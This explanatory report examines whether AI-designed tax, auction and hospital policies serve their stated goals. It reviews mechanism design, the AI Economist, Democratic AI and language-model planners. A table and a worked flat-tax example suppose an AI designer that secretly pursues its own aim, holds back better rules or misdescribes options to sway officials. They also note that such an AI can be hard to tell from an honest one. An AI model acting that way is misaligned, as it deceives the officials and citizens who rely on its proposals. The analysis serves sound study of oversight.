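# Can AI-designed policies serve their stated goals when the policy-maker is misaligned?

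## What is an AI-designed policy, and who can be misaligned?

An AI-designed policy is a public rule, such as a tax schedule, auction format or subsidy, that an AI system found by searching many possible rules for one that scores well on an objective. People supply the objective and usually decide whether to adopt the result. *Economic World Model* (2026) describes a language model that proposes tax or pension policies, tests them in a simulated economy and selects one based on the results. The score is gross domestic product (GDP) in some tasks and social welfare or the size of a pension fund in others.

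Work of this sort belongs to automated mechanism design, which searches by computer for rules that economists used to derive by hand. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) reviewed its use for auctions, taxes and redistribution, and judged that most of the research was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

The policy-maker is the person or body that chooses the objective and adopts the policy, and it may want something other than what it tells the public. The AI designer, the system that searches for a policy, may also pursue something other than the objective it was given. Whether the policy can still do what the public expects depends a good deal on which of them is misaligned, and a few ideas from economics help to identify this.

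### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired result to rules that would bring it about. Its founder, Leonid Hurwicz, defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages, such as bids or tax returns, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) gives a short account. Designing these rules is difficult because participants know things the designer does not, such as what an object is worth to them, and will misreport them when doing so benefits them.

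In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. A bidder who values a painting at 100 gains nothing by winning it for 100, so she bids less, by an amount that depends on her guesses about the other bidders. William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed that the winner pay the second-highest bid instead. Suppose the best rival bid is 80. Bidding her true value of 100 wins the painting for 80, a gain of 20. Bidding 120 would gain her the same, and bidding 70 would lose the auction. If the best rival bid is 110, bidding 100 loses the auction, but winning with a bid of 120 would leave her 10 worse off. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so she can't do better than bidding 100, whatever the others bid. Economists call a rule with this property incentive compatible. Vickrey's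 design later inspired auctions used in e-commerce, according to Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize*.

Some problems have no perfect solution. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a piano sale in which the seller and buyer each know only their own valuation. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller can gain by asking for more than the piano is worth to her, and the buyer by offering less than it is worth to him. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even in the best equilibrium they trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by more than 1/4. They trade for 9/32 of the possible pairs of valuations, although a sale would benefit both sides for half of them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule that leaves both parties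 free to walk away yields larger expected gains, so an AI could not design one either.

The revelation principle makes the search easier. It lets a designer consider only rules that ask people directly for their private information and make truthful reports their best choice, because these rules can achieve anything that other rules achieve in equilibrium. Even so, deriving rules by hand soon becomes too difficult. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that auction theorists had only partly solved the case of two bidders and two items. This difficulty is much of the reason for using a computer to search.

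The theory doesn't require the designer to be public-spirited. Finding the best rule for society and finding the best rule for whoever picks it are separate problems, but the same methods solve both. The Academy notes in its account that those with the power to select an institution need not select the efficient one, and that we may expect their choice to reflect their own interests.

### Scoring a society

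To search for a good policy, an AI designer needs a number that goes up when the policy gets better. A social welfare function supplies one by combining everybody's well-being, or utility, into a single score. Write $u_i$ for the utility of person $i$ among $n$ people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, who propose letting citizens vote on which function to use, list three standard forms:

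- utilitarian: $W = \sum_i u_i$, the sum of all utilities;
- egalitarian: $W = \min_i u_i$, the utility of the worst-off person;
- Nash: $W = \left(\prod_i u_i\right)^{1/n}$, the geometric mean, which rewards a larger total but falls sharply when anyone has very little.

If one policy gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each, the first has the higher utilitarian score (10 to 8), but the second has the higher egalitarian score (4 to 1) and Nash score (4 to 3). A better search algorithm cannot settle which policy is better, because the disagreement is about values. The same problem arises in serious applications. The AI Economist, a 2022 system that trains simulated workers and a tax-setting planner together, can find tax schedules that the standard theory does not, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that their ranking depends on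 the welfare function chosen.

The public's preferences can only partly decide which function is right. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method, short of letting one person dictate, turns many people's rankings into one consistent social ranking. They suggest using a partial ranking instead, made up of the comparisons on which society broadly agrees. A system is then at fault when it contradicts those comparisons, but where people really do disagree, there is no social preference for it to violate. This standard seems to me too modest for some purposes, but it usefully separates a dispute over values from a betrayal.

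The policy-maker also has to anticipate how people will react. Economists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action first and followers then do whatever is best for them. The leader chooses its action with their reaction in mind. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) calls the leader's strategy "the best response to the best response". In tax policy, the government leads by setting rates and citizens follow by deciding how much to work.

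The word "commits" matters because Vickrey's auction rewards honest bidding only if the seller really charges the second-highest bid. A seller who opens the envelopes, sees a top bid of 100 and invents a rival bid of 99 takes nearly all of the winner's gain. Bidders who suspect this will go back to bidding less than the item is worth to them.

### From the public goal to the outcome

A chain of eight items connects what citizens want to what they get: public goal, stated goal, written objective, AI designer, proposed rule, adopted rule, executed rule and outcome. In the case of pensions, citizens want security in old age (the public goal), and a minister promises a sustainable pension system (the stated goal). An AI designer cannot maximise "sustainable", so someone must pick a formula, which becomes the written objective. *Economic World Model* uses the accumulation of money in the pension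 fund as a measurable proxy. The AI designer searches over retirement ages and contribution rates and proposes a combination (the proposed rule), which a legislature amends and passes (the adopted rule). The executed rule is what an agency's staff and software actually apply, and the outcome is how people end up living under it. The fund can grow because people retire later and pay in more, which may or may not be what they wanted.

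Korinek and Balwit describe a shorter version of this chain, in which a person delegating a task to an AI system must identify the goal, convey it, and have the system translate it into the right actions. Public policy adds links because the person delegating is already acting on behalf of others. Goals can get lost between levels even when everyone acts in good faith. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a social media platform, then ad impressions for its advertisers, then quarterly revenue for the markets. It describes the same pattern in education, where political pressure turns attention to test scores and the aim of forming creative or well-rounded citizens goes unspoken.

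A bad outcome therefore does not reveal which link failed, or whether anyone was misaligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that an aligned AI system can do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to do none. It adds that if nobody fixed the intention beforehand, critics can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, so it proposes fixing the target in advance and assessing the system against it. For policy, this means writing down the stated goal and the objective before the results come in.

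### Misaligned with whom?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a misaligned AI system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The context matters a great deal in policy because the user is an official, whose intentions may conflict with society's. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by always naming an "alignment target", the group whose goals the AI system shares. Korinek and Balwit name two such targets: the system's operator, for direct alignment, and society, including everyone the system affects, for social alignment.

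Better direct alignment brings the policy closer to the public goal if the policy-maker's aims are sound, but if the policy-maker wants private gain, it delivers that gain more efficiently. *Misalignment or misuse?* distinguishes a system whose goals match the target's current goals from one whose goals continue to match as the target's goals change. If an official started out honest and later cared mainly about re-election, an AI designer of the second kind would adopt the new goal too.

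Misaligned policy-makers are a familiar problem, and the economist James Buchanan spent much of his career studying it. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2003), he was influenced by Knut Wicksell, who warned economists against treating government as "a benevolent despot". The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* in Buchanan's honour called it hard to believe that people in politics shed their self-interest and become "economic eunuchs". Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list special interests and re-election as common reasons why policy-makers drift from the public's interests, and give this as one reason to use AI. But an AI that designs policies gets its objective from somebody, and it may also have a misalignment of its own.

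| Link | What a misaligned policy-maker can do | What a misaligned AI designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public goal to stated goal | Announce an aim that few citizens share | Little, unless it advises on the announcement |
| Stated goal to written objective | Write a formula for its private aim | Little, unless it drafts the formula |
| Written objective to AI designer | Little; it wants a faithful tool | Pursue something other than the formula |
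| AI designer to proposed rule | Restrict which rules the search may consider | Put forward a rule that suits its own aim, or hold back a better one |
| Proposed rule to adopted rule | Amend the proposal, shelve it, or ask for another | Sway the choice by misdescribing the options |
| Adopted rule to executed rule | Apply the rule selectively, or divert the money | Little, unless it also administers the rule |
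| Executed rule to outcome | Little; citizens' reactions decide | Little, for the same reason |

Each of these links can also fail when everyone is sincere. An official may misjudge what citizens want, or a simulation may inaccurately predict how they will react.

### A flat tax on three people

Three people earn wages of 1, 2 and 4 per unit of labour. Someone who supplies an amount $l$ of labour at wage $w$ earns $wl$, but the effort is as bad for them as losing $l^2/2$ of income. The government takes a fraction $t$ of all income and shares out the revenue equally. Each person represents a large group, so nobody considers their own effect on the shared revenue when deciding how much to work.

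The citizens are the followers. Each chooses $l$ to maximise $(1-t)wl - l^2/2$, which gives $l = w(1-t)$ and an income of $w^2(1-t)$. Incomes add up to $(1+4+16)(1-t) = 21(1-t)$, revenue is $21t(1-t)$, and each person's share of it is $7t(1-t)$. Putting the labour choice back in, a person with wage $w$ ends up with utility

$$u_w = \frac{w^2(1-t)^2}{2} + 7t(1-t).$$

The leader now picks $t$, and the best choice depends on the objective.

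A utilitarian adds up the three utilities and gets $\frac{21}{2}(1-t^2)$, which is highest at $t = 0$. Utility here rises one for one with money, so moving money from rich to poor leaves the sum unchanged, but the tax lowers the sum by discouraging work. An egalitarian looks only at the poorest person, whose utility is $(1-t)^2/2 + 7t(1-t)$. Its slope is $6 - 13t$, so the best rate is $6/13$, or about 0.46. The best rate under the Nash function is about 0.28. A policy-maker who wants the most revenue maximises $21t(1-t)$ and chooses 0.50.

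| Tax rate | Use of the revenue | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none raised | 0.500 | 2.000 | 8.000 | 10.500 |
| 0.28 | shared out | 1.670 | 2.448 | 5.558 | 9.677 |
| 0.46 (6/13) | shared out | 1.885 | 2.320 | 4.059 | 8.263 |
| 0.50 | shared out | 1.875 | 2.250 | 3.750 | 7.875 |
| 0.50 | kept by the official | 0.125 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 2.625 |

Suppose the official announces a tax to help the poorest but tells the AI designer to maximise revenue. The written objective then differs from the stated goal, and the AI designer, perfectly aligned with the official, proposes a rate of 0.50. If the official still shares out the money as promised, the poorest person has 1.875 instead of the best attainable 1.885. The loss is small because, in this economy, the rate that raises the most money is close to the rate that helps her most. An AI designer that was told to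 help the poorest but secretly pursued revenue would also propose 0.50, and an outsider who saw only the rate would struggle to tell either case from an honest policy with a small error.

If the official keeps the money, the poorest person's utility drops to 0.125, a quarter of what she would have with no tax. Nobody's hours change, because the choice $l = w(1-t)$ does not depend on where the revenue goes, so total income is still 10.5 and revenue is still 5.25. The three citizens could disagree about whether a tax rate of 0 or 0.46 is better, since the richest loses almost half of her utility when the rate rises from 0 to 0.46. But they would all agree that the official should not keep the revenue, because that lowers each citizen's utility by 1.75.

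## How do AI systems design economic rules, and how well do the rules work?

The flat tax on three people had a single rate to set, and calculus was enough to find it. A schedule with seven income brackets and 21 possible rates in each has about 1.8 billion versions, and changing one rate can alter what people in the other brackets earn. Researchers have searched for good rules by writing the problem as equations for a computer to solve, training a simulated government alongside simulated taxpayers, training a system to win people's votes, and asking language models to write rules as text or code. In every case they judged a rule by its score on an objective, which they nearly always chose themselves.

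### Auctions as an optimisation problem

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised automated mechanism design in 2002, according to *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020). They had a computer find the best rule for one situation at a time, whereas theorists usually look for a formula that covers many situations. The computer worked from the possible outcomes, the valuations that each participant might hold, the probability of each valuation, and an objective.

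Take a seller with one painting, which is worth nothing to her, and one buyer, who values it at 10 or at 4 with equal probability. A rule here consists of four numbers. A buyer who reports a high valuation gets the painting with probability $x_H$ and pays $p_H$, and a buyer who reports a low one gets it with probability $x_L$ and pays $p_L$. A seller who wants revenue solves

$$\max\ \tfrac12 p_H + \tfrac12 p_L$$

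subject to

$$10x_H - p_H \ge 10x_L - p_L,\qquad 4x_L - p_L \ge 4x_H - p_H,$$

$$10x_H - p_H \ge 0,\qquad 4x_L - p_L \ge 0.$$

The upper two constraints make honesty the buyer's best choice, and the lower two ensure that she loses nothing by taking part. The objective and constraints are all linear, so standard software solves the problem at once. The best rule charges 10 and sells only to a buyer with the high valuation, for an average revenue of 5. A buyer with the low valuation doesn't get the painting, even though she wants it and the seller doesn't. Now suppose the designer changes only the first line of the program, so that it maximises the value that the sale creates, $5x_H + 2x_L$. The best rule then always sells, at a price of 4 or less, and the average value created rises from 5 to 7.

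Programs like this soon become too large to solve. With two bidders, two items and ten possible values for each item, each bidder has 100 possible valuations, and the program must specify an allocation and payments for each of the 10,000 possible pairs of reports. With 100 possible values for each item, there are 100 million pairs.

RegretNet, a system that Paul Dütting and colleagues published in 2019, replaces this long list of numbers with two neural networks. One takes in the bids and decides who gets what, and the other decides what each bidder pays. Training repeats a short loop. The program draws sample valuations and looks for the false bid that would benefit each bidder most. It then adjusts both networks to raise the seller's revenue, with a penalty for whatever bidders could gain by lying. That gain is the bidder's regret:

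$$\text{regret}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{b}\, u_i(b, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i})\right].$$

Here $v_i$ is her true valuation, $b$ is any bid she might make, $v_{-i}$ stands for the other bids, and $u_i$ is what she gains from the auction. The earlier bidder values a painting at 100, and the highest rival bid is 80. Her regret is 0 under Vickrey's rule. If winners pay their own bids, she gains nothing by bidding 100 and gains 19 by bidding 81, so her regret is at least 19.

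Training brings regret close to zero but doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero, so the resulting auctions are only approximately truthful. Tacchetti and colleagues report that RegretNet reproduces the optimal auction in settings where theorists have proved one, and raises more revenue than earlier designs in settings where they have not. The matches are a good sign for RegretNet's designs in the unsolved settings, but they don't prove that those designs are optimal.

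RegretNet's objective is the auctioneer's revenue, which suits an auction house. A government selling licences to build hospitals may care more about who gets them than about the money. Tacchetti and colleagues describe other networks designed for this aim. The networks learn how to return surplus payments to bidders while keeping honest bidding the best strategy and still giving each item to whoever values it most.

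A guarantee that bidders will bid honestly in a single auction may also fail when the same bidders compete repeatedly. In one simulation that Tacchetti and colleagues cite, bidding algorithms learned to collude on low bids, and did so more often when winners paid their own bids than under Vickrey's rule. Auctions where winners paid their own bids became more competitive when bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won.

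### Training taxpayers and the tax-setter together

The designer of a tax has to predict how much people will respond by working less, trading less or moving income from one year to another, whereas the designer of a truthful auction does not have to predict how people will bid. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) uses two-level reinforcement learning, in which simulated workers and the planner that sets their taxes both learn by trial and error. Each worker is a neural network, as is the planner, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely.

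The workers live in a small simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build. They move around a grid collecting wood and stone, which they sell to each other or use to build houses. The most skilled can earn up to 30 coins per house and the least skilled about 10. Each run lasts ten tax years. The planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of a year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally at the end of it. Each worker maximises

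$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L,$$

where $C$ is the worker's stock of coins after tax, $L$ is the effort spent so far, and $\eta > 0$ makes an extra coin worth less to someone who already has many.

Zheng and colleagues chose two objectives for the planner and trained it separately on each. Under what they call the utilitarian objective, the planner maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which, unlike in the plain utilitarian sum, a worker with half the income counts twice as much. Under the alternative, the planner maximises productivity, the total of all incomes, multiplied by an index of equality:

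$$\text{equality} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}.$$

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the $N$ workers. The equality index is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one person has everything. For two people with 9 coins and 1 coin, the Gini coefficient is 0.4 and equality is 0.2, so the score, which is equality times total coins, is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Two people with 4 coins each score 8. The score leaves out effort, so it does not penalize a schedule that drives people to exhaustion.

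Training everybody at once is unstable. Each change in the rates changes what the workers ought to do, and workers who have not yet adapted give the planner a misleading score. Zheng and colleagues therefore staged the training:

1. The workers start without labour costs or taxes, because heavy early losses can teach them to do nothing at all.
2. Labour costs rise gradually, and then taxes do.
3. The tax rates are close to random at this stage, so the workers learn to respond to many different schedules.
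4. After about 30 million steps, the planner begins to choose rates that raise its score, while the workers continue to adapt.

When the planner started too early, it failed to improve.

#### The comparison with Saez

The strongest rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on the next coin that somebody with income $z$ earns:

$$T'(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e}.$$

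$G(z)$ is the weight the objective gives to people who earn more than $z$, and $a(z)$ describes how quickly incomes thin out above that point. The elasticity $e$ is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. If the objective gives the rich no weight ($G = 0$) and $a = 2$, the best tax rate falls from 67% when $e = 0.25$ to 33% when $e = 1$, because people respond more strongly to the tax.

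Zheng and colleagues first tried a simple economy of 100 workers who each make one decision, where Saez's formula is known to be right. The trained planner arrived at almost the same rates. In Gather-Trade-Build, where the formula's assumptions fail, the planner did better than the formula. With four workers, it beat Saez by more than 8% on weighted utilities and more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. (The 2020 version of the study had reported a 16% gain on equality times productivity.)

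The comparison was fair in one respect, because Zheng and colleagues gave the formula whichever elasticity made it perform best. That value was about 3, while a standard regression on the simulated data would have suggested 0.87. The two values differ because the formula treats each person's response as independent of everyone else's. In the simulation, a higher tax rate on large incomes led the best builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the poorest workers, who sold them. The planner could learn about this effect, which the formula leaves out. The simulation doesn't show how much the effect would matter in a real economy, and Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

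The planner learned unusual tax schedules. With four workers, it set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and above, a pattern Zheng and colleagues describe as neither progressive nor regressive. Reviewing the study in 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues noted rates above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% on lower incomes. They called these rates regressive and unlikely to be politically palatable. High rates on small incomes do not by themselves make the poor worse off, since everybody receives an equal share of the revenue. In the four-worker economy, the most skilled builder transferred 46% more to the others than under the rival schedules. But a minister would still have to defend the rates in public, and Zheng and colleagues concede that the economies are too complex to explain intuitively why the planner chose them.

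High earners in the simulation also learned to reduce their tax by alternating years of high and low income, although they had no way to hide income. If the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20% on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax. If she earns all 200 in the first year and rests in the second, she pays 70. This tactic did not appear under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. The trained planner lost revenue to it but still collected more than any rival.

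Repeated training runs in the same economy produced similar schedules, which suggests that the results are not flukes. However, this consistency does not show that the schedules are optimal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that these algorithms can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that something is wrong, and nobody knows the true optimum for Gather-Trade-Build.

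#### The trial with people

The 2020 study included a test on human players. Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, put them in groups of four, and paid them according to how well they did in the game under each of four tax systems. They removed trading from the game because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and they cut the tax bracket thresholds to a third of their original values because people earned less than the simulated workers. They chose the tax schedule from several that had done well in simulation.

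On equality times productivity, the AI's schedule did about as well as Saez's, and its advantage was statistically significant only over having no taxes. On welfare weighted towards the poor, it beat all three rivals. People also behaved in ways that the simulated workers had not, such as trapping each other in corners or blocking access to wood and stone. Tacchetti and colleagues call the results "somewhat equivocal" and note that only an earlier version of the paper included them. The trial shows that an AI-designed schedule can compete with the alternatives when people play a simple game. Its most serious weakness seems to me to be the lack of trading, since trade was one of the main ways the schedule had outperformed Saez's in simulation.

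According to Tacchetti and colleagues, a later study applied the same framework to the COVID-19 pandemic. It combined models of infection and unemployment to find a policy predicted to keep deaths low without undue job losses. Here too, someone had to decide how to weigh deaths against job losses before the search could begin. Zheng and colleagues knew that such choices invite abuse, and warned that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide behind the AI.

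### Rules that win votes

A designer who does not want to pick a welfare function can ask people which rule they prefer. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system trained at DeepMind to design rules that would win a majority vote. The researchers still chose the objective, but they chose the number of votes, so the players' preferences determined which rules scored well.

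The experiment used an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player chooses how much to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule determines each player's share. If the fund is shared equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so each is tempted to contribute nothing, although all four would gain if everyone contributed.

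Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three standard ones, which they named after positions in political philosophy. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the three poorer players each put in their 2 coins. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
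| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. Equal sharing leads people to stop contributing, and the libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the richer player back only half of what she put in. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer, which left less for everyone to share.

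To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game, then trained neural networks to imitate the players' contributions and votes. They used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the votes of these simulated players, since training on live players would have been too slow and expensive. Finally, they tested the rule on new people, added the new data to the old, and repeated the process.

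The AI's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one because both reward people for the fraction of their coins they contribute. But the AI's rule returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It therefore favours those who start with less and punishes free riders, a combination that does not belong to any one political camp. The system had no memory of earlier rounds, so the researchers could draw its whole rule as a simple chart.

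In the tests, groups played one game under the AI's rule and one under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for more money. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the study, also describes a contest with human designers. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour to redistribute the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won.

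| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule | Number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 1,744 |
| AI rule trained on selfish simulated players | 57.2% | 736 |
| Trained human designers | 63.3% | 244 |

The narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule matters most, because that rule was the strongest of a family of alternatives in a tournament among the cloned players. The AI's advantage disappeared when inequality was greatest, with 10 coins for one player and 2 for each of the others. In that case it won 47.4% of the votes, too close to half to show which rule voters preferred.

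The contest with the rule trained on selfish players shows why the researchers modeled their own simulated players on real people. The selfish players cared only about their own payoffs, and the rule that won their votes gave nearly everything to the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer majority lost out as well. When all four players started with the same amount, the two AI-designed rules were about equally popular.

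A successor, HCMD-zero (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), needs less help from its designers. The researchers started with a random redistribution rule and had each group play two games under it, then vote for the one they preferred. The games differed only because people happened to play differently. The researchers trained cloned players on these votes and improved the rule by having it compete against copies of itself for the clones' votes. They then had a new group of people play under the improved rule. They collected new data each round because people changed how they played when the rule changed, so clones trained in early rounds predicted later behaviour less well.

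After seven rounds, the method produced a rule much like the earlier one, using about a quarter as many games. The new rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The similarity of the two rules is perhaps better evidence than the vote, since the second search began without any of the standard rules to compete against. But both studies used the same game, and the researchers decided what players could do in it and that a simple majority would determine the best rule.

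### Language models that write the rules

The planners in these studies are neural networks built for one task, which makes them hard to adapt and, in the case of taxes, hard to understand. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models, which can read a description of an economy and propose a policy. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one to design income taxes for 100 simulated workers, who were also language models.

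Each worker has a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success, and an earning power drawn from a distribution that matches US census data. The worker reads about its recent income and taxes, then replies with the number of hours it will work. At the end of each tax year, the planner reads a summary of incomes and utilities, along with the best tax schedules so far, and proposes to raise or lower the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The language model's weights do not change during this process. It learns only from the text it reads, a technique known as in-context reinforcement learning. Karten and colleagues chose the objective, which is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income.

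The planner reached 90% of the best attainable welfare when tax years lasted 128 steps, but only 62% when they lasted 8, because it evaluated tax schedules before workers had finished reacting to them. In one version, deleting the advice to stick with successful schedules from the instructions cut the figure from 85% to 63%.

The planner did worse than the Saez benchmarks in two tests, although Karten and colleagues say in their abstract that it improves on Saez's solutions. In a test with the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over current federal rates. A schedule found by adjusting rates step by step, which Karten and colleagues treat as the Saez benchmark, raised it by 114%. Saez's formula also did better than the planner in a simpler test with three brackets. However, both benchmarks started from the planner's solution, so they might have done worse without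 it.

The 93% also needs careful interpretation, because in the seven-bracket test a worker's utility falls sharply if the language model judges that someone with that worker's biography would be dissatisfied with the tax. Some of the gain may therefore come from schedules that please these fictional characters, and it is uncertain how well they represent real taxpayers. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model far weaker than today's best, so 90% should not be taken as the limit of what language models can do. Karten and colleagues also tried a variant in which the workers elect the planner.

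#### Hospital rules as readable programs

A tax schedule is a list of numbers, but many regulations are conditional. For example, a bonus may shrink when waiting times grow. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write hospital policies as short computer programs that an auditor can read line by line. The programs set doctors' financial incentives, the size of the bonus pool, the hospital's capacity and the weights in its performance score.

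The search works by a kind of evolution. The language model edits a program from a library of existing ones, and a simulator called Medi-Sim runs the edited program to simulate how doctors and other staff respond. They can exaggerate how ill patients are to bill more (up-coding), pick easier patients, delay treatment, put in less effort, or change who gets scarce resources. The search scores the results, keeps the better programs and repeats. In this study, the simulated staff follow fixed types of formula and are not language models.

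Wang and colleagues ran the search with different objectives. One rewarded only profit. A mixed objective rewarded the hospital's funds and reputation and penalized up-coding, turning patients away, unsafe waits and other harms.

| Objective | Program | Up-coding | Patients turned away | Hospital funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit-seeking starting program | 0.758 | 0.068 | 7,288 |
| Profit | After the search | 0.807 | 0.068 | 7,354 |
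| Mixed | Best starting program | 0.000 | 0.058 | 5,446 |
| Mixed | After the search | 0.000 | 0.033 | 5,481 |

When the objective was profit, the search produced a program that made slightly more money through more up-coding. With the mixed objective, it produced a program that does no up-coding, turns away half as many patients as the first, and keeps 75% of its funds. The same language model and simulator produced both programs, so the difference comes from the objective the researchers set.

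The search contributed less than this comparison suggests. The best starting program for the mixed objective already had no up-coding and made almost as much money as the program the search produced. The search greatly reduced the number of patients turned away, but made waits slightly longer. When Wang and colleagues supplied only neutral starting programs, the search found nothing similar. It could also edit some of the formulas that determine how the simulated staff respond, which a hospital administrator can't do with real doctors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes to how the simulated staff behave rather than from better rules.

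A separate experiment with the simulator showed how a rule can move a problem elsewhere. More frequent audits reduced up-coding, a form of billing fraud, but staff picked easier patients more than twice as often as before. The audits would have counted as a success under an objective that measured only billing fraud.

#### Steering a whole economy

Taxes and hospital payments usually stay fixed for a while, but central banks and finance ministries adjust their policies as events unfold. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) puts a small language model in this position by connecting it to six simulators, most of them based on well-known economic models. The simulators are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead while random shocks hit the economy.

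Each turn, the language model reads the state of the economy and a signal of how public discussion of it has changed. It picks a policy lever, such as monetary or fiscal policy, and says how far to move it. The simulator rejects moves outside set limits, advances the economy by one period and returns a score based on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(y_{t+h,j} - y_j^{*})^2,$$

which adds up how far each variable $j$, such as inflation or unemployment, strays from its target $y_j^{*}$ over the next $H$ periods. Dubey and colleagues choose the targets and the weights $w_j$, and these can decide which policy wins. Suppose one policy misses the inflation target by 2 points and the unemployment target by 1, while another does the reverse. With equal weights, both have a loss of 5. If inflation counts double, the losses are 9 and 6, and the policy that tolerates more unemployment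 comes out ahead.

Training a model on this score is difficult because economic policies take time to work. A rise in interest rates may not bring benefits until several quarters later, after the model has made other decisions, so it is hard to tell which decision helped. Dubey and colleagues compare how two training methods handle this delay. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the outcome from each stage, so it can credit individual decisions. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) runs several copies of the same economy and compares their total scores, so every decision in a run gets the same credit. Dubey and colleagues expect PPO's advantage to grow as delays get longer.

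The score also includes a small penalty for every intervention, to discourage needlessly large moves. This creates a problem that Dubey and colleagues call an "inaction ravine". Acting lowers the score immediately and the benefits come later, so a model that has never seen a successful intervention may learn that doing nothing is safest. They test whether starting training with examples from a simple rule-based controller helps the model overcome this. They also report the economic loss separately from the training score, so that a model doesn't look successful if it scores well while the economy does badly.

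Dubey and colleagues compare the trained model with doing nothing, random moves, the same model without training, and a simple stabilisation rule. Their evaluation also includes shocks from the COVID-19 pandemic and surprises in European Central Bank policy. For the policy surprises, they judge the model by the direction and timing of its response and by how well it stabilises the simulated economy, not by whether it matches what the bank did.

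## What would a self-interested policy-maker do with a better design tool?

The researchers who trained these planners had nothing to gain from the resulting taxes or hospital rules, but a minister often has something to gain from such policies. Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The Roman satirist Juvenal thought it useless to put wives under guard because the guards couldn't be trusted either. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought the daily news showed that Glaucon was wrong, and asked how well oversight can work.

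A mechanism's design covers only legal moves, such as bids or tax returns, but people can also make illegal ones, such as bribing the auctioneer. Hurwicz called the game that includes both kinds the "true game", and counted enforcement as successful when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones. An equilibrium of the legal game doesn't guarantee successful enforcement. RegretNet, for instance, estimates what a bidder could gain from a false bid, but not what she could gain from a bribe or what the seller could gain by inventing a rival bid.

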